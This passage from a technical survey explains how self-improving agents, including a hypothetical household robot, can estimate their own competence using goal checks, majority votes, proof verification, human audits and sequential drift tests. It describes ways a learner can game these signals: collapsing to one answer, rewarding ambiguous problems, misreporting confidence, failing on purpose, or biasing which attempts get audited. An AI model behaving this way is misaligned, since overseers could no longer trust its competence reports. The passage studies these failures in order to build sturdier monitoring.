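An agent that labels its own problems can also write them. He et al. describe several systems in which one model writes problems and another learns to solve them, using majority votes as labels. In R-Zero, the problem-writing model gets the most reward when the solver is about 50% confident, and it loses reward for writing repetitive problems. Self-Questioning Language Models (SQLM) similarly rewards problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

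Medium difficulty makes sense as a target because the solver learns nothing when all its attempts agree. If a share p of attempts matches the majority answer, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. But without an answer key, the writer can judge difficulty only from the solver's behaviour. The solver's answers may split evenly because it has half mastered a problem, or because the problem is ambiguous or lacks information. For example, the solver might assume different speeds when asked "A train leaves at noon and travels 60 miles. When does it arrive?", and the writer would get a high reward for a question with no answer.

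The labels are also less reliable at this level of difficulty. Even if the solver is well calibrated, a label with only half the votes is wrong half the time. Wilson and colleagues' account suggests the solver could still learn from such labels if the errors were unrelated. But one writer may produce many problems of the same kind, and the solver may make the same mistake on all of them. The penalty for repetition should help, provided it detects similar reasoning as well as similar wording.

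Training also changes which problems count as medium difficulty. By the sharpening formula with β = 1, one update can raise an answer's share from 50% to as much as 73%, whether or not the answer is right. The writer then gets less reward for that problem and switches to others, so any mistake the solver has become confident about remains. If the solver came to give the same answer to every problem, every problem would look easy.

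CPMobius, another system He and colleagues describe, rewards the writer for changes in the solver's performance. This reward tracks learning progress more closely, so a confusing problem would earn little unless practising it helped. The reward still depends on how the system measures performance, because a rise in agreement alone could look like progress. Absolute Zero avoids this difficulty for programming tasks by running code to get the correct answers, which gives the agent a goal check instead of a vote.

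## How should a continuous self-assessment be designed?

Suppose a household robot practises 50 skills and uses a language model to plan and answer questions. Sensors or software can check the results of 30 skills, such as opening a drawer. Only a person or a learned detector can judge the results of another ten, such as folding a towel. Five involve answering questions with one right answer, such as how many plates a cupboard holds. The robot discovered the last five skills and knows them only by skill code. It makes 10,000 attempts in each round of training, about 200 per skill, and needs a competence estimate for each skill that stays useful as its policy changes.

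### Defining success

The designer should write down each skill's starting conditions, time limit and required result before training begins. For opening the middle drawer, the robot might have to open it at least 20 cm within 30 seconds and leave the other drawers shut. The last requirement guards against the wrong-drawer errors that Luo and colleagues found. For stacking, the block might have to stay up for five seconds. The starting conditions matter because a robot that succeeds nine times in ten from easy positions may do much worse from others.

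The definition should also include the mastery threshold, which depends on how serious a failure would be. A 90% success rate may be enough for folding towels but not for carrying glasses.

The five discovered skills have no stated goal. The designer can run each code several times, look at what it usually does, and write a goal check for any result worth keeping. The robot should also save a copy of the discriminator to detect forgetting.

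### Choosing the signal

| Signal | What it needs | How the learner can influence it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal check | A stated goal and a test of the result | By reaching states that pass the test without achieving the goal | Passes some failures; gives a verdict only after the attempt |
| Discriminator | Skill codes and the states visited | By making skills differ in trivial ways | Rates useless skills highly; can miss forgetting |
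| Self-model | A model of the task, or outcomes of earlier attempts | By choosing plans whose chances the model overestimates | Misses whatever the model leaves out |
| Agreement | Several attempts with comparable results | By giving the same answer every time | Counts shared mistakes as successes |
| Stated confidence | An agent that can report a probability, and outcomes to calibrate it | By reporting whatever earns most reward, or failing on purpose after a low forecast | Usually too high; often separates successes from failures poorly |

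Where a goal check exists, its results should be the main evidence of competence. A self-model or stated confidence can forecast the next result. For the ten skills that rely on a learned detector, the designer has to measure the detector's error rates on this robot, because published rates often don't carry over.

For the five question-answering skills, repeated attempts provide easily collected evidence, but training on the majority vote can make a model give the same answer to every question. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the vote only to decide which answer to check. The model makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem, and the most frequent answer goes to a verifier. One part of the verifier translates the problem and answer into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A second part checks that the translation keeps the meaning, and a third tries up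 to 16 times to prove the statement. If it succeeds, attempts with that answer receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0.

A failed proof is inconclusive, because the answer may be wrong, the translation may be bad, or the proof may be too hard to find. In that case, the method uses a fallback reward called ResZero. It slightly penalises the majority answer and ranks the remaining answers by popularity, with rewards that add up to zero. If four attempts give answer A, three give B and one gives C, then with the setting used in the experiments, each A attempt gets a reward of −0.0025, each B attempt gets about 0.086, and the C attempt gets about −0.25.

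Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 problems. The table gives average accuracy over nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming, instruction-following and general knowledge.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| Majority vote | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Proof check; nothing if unproved | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
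| Proof check; majority vote if unproved | 28.3% | 30.6% | 34.2% |
| Proof check; ResZero if unproved | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Answer key | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

The rule for inconclusive cases matters as much as the proof check itself. On average, the check alone gained 0.8 points over majority voting, and the fallback added another 1.3 points. The full method did about as well as using an answer key. Rewarding the majority answer after a failed proof was worse than plain voting in all three models, and two of them fell to 0% on both sets of AIME competition problems.

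The share of majority answers that the verifier proved was also a good self-assessment. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 53.0% to 70.7% during training, while the true accuracy of the majority answers rose from 50.9% to 67.9%. The gap stayed below three points even though the model was training on these verdicts. The gap was small partly by luck, because two kinds of error nearly cancelled. About 15% of the answers that the verifier accepted were wrong, and it failed to prove 12% of the right ones. Lean does not accept invalid proofs, so the false acceptances came from translations that changed the problem.

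The method has other weaknesses. The translation step produced valid Lean for 97% of problems in one outside set but only 67% in AIME 2025. Verification at first added about 200 seconds to a 100-second training step, although stored results reduce this later. On 5% to 9% of problems, the majority was wrong while a minority attempt was right. The fallback also rewards answer B without evidence, so when A is right but unproved, training moves the model away from A.

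Few household questions can be settled by formal proof, but the robot can divide the work in the same way. It could count the plates from several camera angles, use the most common count, and occasionally take the plates out to check it.

### Separating the assessor from the policy

If the assessor and the policy share weights, every update to the policy also changes the assessor. Gaven and colleagues got their best results when the two had separate trainable weights. The robot's assessor should have its own weights. It should learn only from test results, and its estimates should not serve as rewards.

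Where no check exists, the reward has to come from another source, such as a majority vote among the learner's own answers. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways to make that vote harder for the learner to influence. In the first, a larger model rephrases each question, and the majority answer to the rephrased question becomes the label for the original, and vice versa. In the second, a slower-changing copy of the learner supplies the answers for the vote. After each update, the copy's weights move towards the learner's current weights, by 1% of the gap early in training and 0.01% at the end. A third version combines the two methods.

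The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 problems from the DAPO set.

| Source of the label | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.2% | 26.2% | 21.1% |
| Current model's vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 40.8% |
| Vote on a rephrased question | 73.8% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Slower copy's vote | 77.8% | 91.9% | 48.5% |
| Both | 79.2% | 90.5% | 49.0% |
| Answer key | 83.6% | 85.1% | 52.9% |

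The slower copy helped more than rephrasing did. It beat the answer key on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, but the key was better on the two harder sets. With rephrasing, training stayed stable on the MATH problems, but the model still collapsed on DAPO. Collapse remains possible because the current model answers both versions of each question and can learn to answer 0 to both.

Part of the benefit of rephrasing came from more varied training questions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on MATH scored 89.8% on GSM8K with ordinary voting on the original questions, 93.5% with ordinary voting on both the original and rephrased questions, and 93.7% when labels were exchanged between the two versions. The slower copy also has to keep learning. After training on DAPO, the same model scored 88.4% on GSM8K with a copy that never changed and 94.0% with a copy that followed the model.

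He et al. classify the rephrasing method as an intrinsic reward and argue that all such methods eventually collapse, though at different times. The slower copy did not collapse in these experiments, but it follows the policy and would eventually adopt any mistake that persists. It can make training more stable, but the robot still needs independent evidence to learn how often the copy is right.

### Setting the test schedule

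The robot can use 10% of its attempts as tests, without added random variation, as Colas and colleagues' simulated arm did. This gives 1,000 tests per round, or 20 per skill. Results from 20 tests are too noisy to establish mastery, so the assessor should also learn from earlier rounds and similar skills.

Testing every skill equally is wasteful when most skills are stable. The robot could give every skill ten tests and use the other 500 where practice results suggest a change or where an estimate is close to a decision threshold. Surprises during an attempt, like those that trigger a new simulation in Conlon and colleagues' method, could also prompt extra tests.

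If the robot tests some skills more often than others, it has to weight the results. Suppose it tests 40 skills ten times each, with 90% competence in each, and another ten skills 60 times each, with 50% competence in each. It succeeds in 66% of all tests, but its average competence over the 50 skills is 82%. It can get the right figure by calculating the success rate for each skill first and then averaging those rates.

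After a training update, the robot can check its question-answering skills with few or no labels by giving the old and new versions the same questions. If both versions give the same answer, the update cannot have changed whether that answer is right. If they differ on 2% of questions, accuracy can have changed by at most two percentage points, which the robot can establish without labels. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) builds a test on this fact. When too many answers differ, the test requires labels only for a random sample of the questions where the versions disagree. In replayed updates, this took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling questions at random. The test cleared 56% of the harmless updates without any labels. The method requires outputs that can match exactly, so it suits answers better than arm movements.

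### What 100 audits buy

Errors in the goal checks and detectors that score a test carry over into its results. A person can measure those errors by examining a small random sample of attempts. The person's verdicts are external labels, so this relaxes the condition that the agent learns without them, but the agent still needs no labels for the other attempts.

Suppose the robot's self-assessment averages 0.80 over the 10,000 attempts in a round, and a person audits 100 of them. For each audited attempt, the robot subtracts the outcome (1 or 0) from its self-assessment. If these differences average 0.25, the corrected estimate is

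0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55.

If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.45, the standard error is 0.45/√100 = 0.045, and the 95% interval is 0.55 ± 1.96 × 0.045, or about 0.46 to 0.64. Averaging over 10,000 self-assessments adds almost no uncertainty.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this kind of correction for predictions from any machine-learning system. It works even if the predictor is badly biased, because the audited attempts reveal the bias.

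Most of the precision in this example comes from the audits. The 100 outcomes alone would also give an estimate of about 0.55, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.65. Adding the self-assessments narrows the interval about as much as 22 more audits would. If the self-assessments separated successes from failures well enough to bring the standard deviation of the differences down to 0.30, the interval would be 0.49 to 0.61. Getting an interval that narrow from audits alone would take about 275 of them.

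A poor self-assessment can even widen the interval. If its values vary with a standard deviation of 0.20 but have no relation to the outcomes, the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.54, compared with 0.50 for the outcomes alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* gives a version of the formula that multiplies each prediction by a weight λ:

average of λ × prediction over the unaudited attempts + average of (outcome − λ × prediction) over the audited ones.

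The estimate is essentially the correction above at λ = 1 and ignores the predictions at λ = 0. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that it is unbiased for any fixed λ. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data, so useless predictions get little weight.

The corrected figure is an average over all 50 skills, and 100 audits in total allow only about two per skill. An average excess of 0.25 could mean that every estimate is 0.25 too high, or that half are accurate and the rest are 0.50 too high. Getting an interval this narrow for each skill would take about 5,000 audits. A plan that needs fewer audits is to check the 30 skills with reliable sensors lightly and concentrate on the towels and other skills that depend on a learned detector.

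*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) describes SSME, a method that estimates accuracy from several classifiers' scores on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. SSME treats the classifiers' scores for each example as a point and assumes that each true answer produces its own cloud of points. The unlabelled examples show the shapes of the clouds, and the labelled ones help show which cloud belongs to which answer. With 20 labels and 1,000 unlabelled examples, SSME estimated accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points on average. Its error was 5.6 times smaller than the error from using the 20 labels alone, but this advantage fell to 3.0 times with 50 labels and 1.6 times with 100.

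The robot could use several success detectors as the classifiers, and the fitted model would also estimate how many attempts succeeded. But SSME, unlike the audit correction, relies on its clouds matching success and failure. If the detectors' scores depended mainly on the lighting, the clouds might separate bright rooms from dark ones. Shanmugam and colleagues also drew the labelled and unlabelled examples from the same source, so labels from an earlier round may not suit a policy that has since changed.

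### Random, separate and fresh audits

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most methods that combine labels with predictions assume that the choice of tasks does not depend on earlier outcomes. Otherwise, the estimate can be wrong, as the audit example shows. Suppose the self-assessment averages 0.93 on half the attempts, of which 78% succeed, and 0.67 on the other half, of which 32% succeed. The overall averages are still 0.80 for the self-assessment and 0.55 for actual success. If the robot submits only its confident attempts for audit, the correction is 0.15 and the estimate is 0.65. If it submits only its doubtful ones, the correction is 0.35 and the estimate is 0.45.

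A program outside the agent should therefore draw the sample. It may pick doubtful attempts more often, such as those that a reviewer looking for bugs has flagged. But every attempt must have a known chance of selection, and the calculation must give more weight to attempts with a smaller chance.

The robot must not train on the audited tasks. If it practised them until it succeeded 90% of the time, a repeat audit would show 90% even if its success rate elsewhere was still 55%. The tasks also need replacing, because designers who adjust the system after each audit gradually fit it to those tasks, even if the robot never trains on them. Balachandran similarly argues that repeated use exhausts fixed test suites.

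### Detecting a change in a skill

The simplest way to detect forgetting is to recalculate the recent success rate after every test and raise an alarm when it looks too low. As with repeated checks for mastery, chance alone will eventually cause a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) applied a standard 5% significance test after every new observation to sequences in which nothing had changed, and 75% of them produced a false alarm.

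A sequential test remains valid when the robot checks its results repeatedly. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts one from Abraham Wald to detect when an agent has got worse. To test whether competence has dropped from 90% to 70%, the robot keeps a score for each skill, starting at 1. A success multiplies the score by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78, and a failure multiplies it by 0.30/0.10 = 3. If competence is still 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × (0.70/0.90) + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how many tests the robot runs.

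If competence is 70% from the start, the score takes a little over 20 tests on average to reach 20, or about one round of training. But with 50 skills, a 5% risk for each could produce two or three false alarms. To keep the total risk at 5%, the robot has to raise the threshold to 1,000, and detection then takes nearly 50 tests. A smaller drop, to 80%, takes more than 160 tests to detect even with a threshold of 20.

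A long record of success also delays the alarm. After 200 tests at 90%, the score is typically below one billionth, and if performance then dropped to 70%, the score would take about 170 more tests to reach 20. Resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1 prevents this delay, but if testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm eventually becomes certain. The guarantee then applies to the average run length, the mean number of tests before a false alarm, which is at least 1,000 per skill at a threshold of 1,000. With 1,000 tests per round over all the skills, the robot should expect at most about one false alarm per round. If each alarm leads to 50 confirming tests, false alarms use up to 5% of the testing budget.

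*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) contrasts this guarantee with a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which often slows detection. A test can keep such a limit if it restarts more carefully. In simulations in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026), a test with restarts stayed within its false-alarm limit, and its detection delay grew only logarithmically with the time before the change. The delay grew faster without restarts.

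Each skill needs its own test. Li monitored a language model product whose quality had dropped slightly on one topic. A test on the pooled results never detected the drop at any of three sampling rates, while separate tests for each topic did.

For skills like folding towels, only a person can establish the true result. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) shows how to run a sequential test when people check only some attempts. The robot updates the score as if the detector's verdict were right. When a person checks an attempt, the robot subtracts the predicted multiplier from the true one, divides the difference by the probability of a check, and adds the result to the predicted multiplier. The average multiplier is then correct even if the detector is biased.

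The correction must never make the score negative, which limits how far apart the multipliers for success and failure can be. With multipliers of 0.78 for a success and 3 for a failure, a person would have to check at least 74% of attempts. If a person checks one attempt in ten, the multiplier for a failure can be at most 1.11 times the multiplier for a success, so evidence accumulates slowly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also combines a few true labels with many predicted ones to raise alarms while controlling the false-alarm rate.

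An alarm on the towels could mean that the robot has got worse or that an update has made the assessor stricter. Li distinguishes these causes with a fixed set of examples that people have already judged. The current assessor regularly rescores them, and a second sequential test monitors the gap between its scores and the human ones. The agent's skill cannot affect the scores on old examples, so a change in the gap must come from the assessor. If both tests raise an alarm within a set period, the method attributes the alarm on the towels to the assessor.

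Li tried this method on language models that grade text, and correctly traced the change to the grader in all 60 runs with an unannounced model update and in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter grading prompt. The second test must be faster than the first, or a change in the grader can at first look like a drop in the agent's skill.

The robot would need human judgements of a frozen set of recordings to check whether the detector has changed, and fresh human audits to check how well the robot performs now. The assessor must not train on the frozen set, and the designer should add new recordings as the robot's failures change.

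### Deciding what the estimate may be used for

Choosing what to practise requires the least accuracy. A constant bias cancels out when the robot subtracts an earlier estimate from a current one, and a mistake wastes only some practice time. Even so, the robot should spend some of its practice on skills picked at random from the full set.

An agent needs calibrated estimates to decide when to ask for help. Under the penalties that Pathak and Krishna set, a robot should ask whenever it has less than about a 0.59 chance of being right. In the audit example, the uncorrected estimates of 0.93 and 0.67 both exceed that threshold, so the robot would always act and lose 5.5 units on average. With the corrected rates of 0.78 and 0.32, it would act on the first half and ask on the second, and its average loss would fall to about 4.4. If each half received 50 of the audits, the 95% intervals would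 be about 0.67 to 0.89 and 0.19 to 0.45. Neither interval includes 0.59, so 100 audits would be enough to settle both decisions.

Deciding when to stop an attempt early requires more than a calibrated forecast. Suppose the robot's forecast of success is perfectly calibrated at every step, starts at 60%, changes gradually, and triggers a stop when it falls to 30%. Every attempt that would have failed is stopped, but 30% of the stopped attempts would have succeeded. The rule therefore stops 57% of all attempts, including 29% of those that would have succeeded. *E-valuator* (2025) makes the same general point, that calibrated scores alone do not limit false alarms. Its sequential test is designed to keep the share of successful attempts it flags below a chosen limit, and it did so on every data set tested.

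The robot should declare a skill mastered only when the lower end of its interval is above the threshold, and it should keep testing the skill afterwards. A report to a user should give the interval, the date and the number of audits, because a user can decide better with "about 55%, between 46% and 64%, from 100 audits this week" than with "80%". When a drift alarm goes off, the robot should go back to asking for help with that skill until new tests or audits explain the change.

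The robot should not train its policy on the competence estimate. Rewards should come from goal checks. Learned detectors can also provide rewards, but only while audits show that their errors do not favour a particular kind of failure. If the designer has to use votes or a slower copy as a reward, the competence estimate must come from other evidence.
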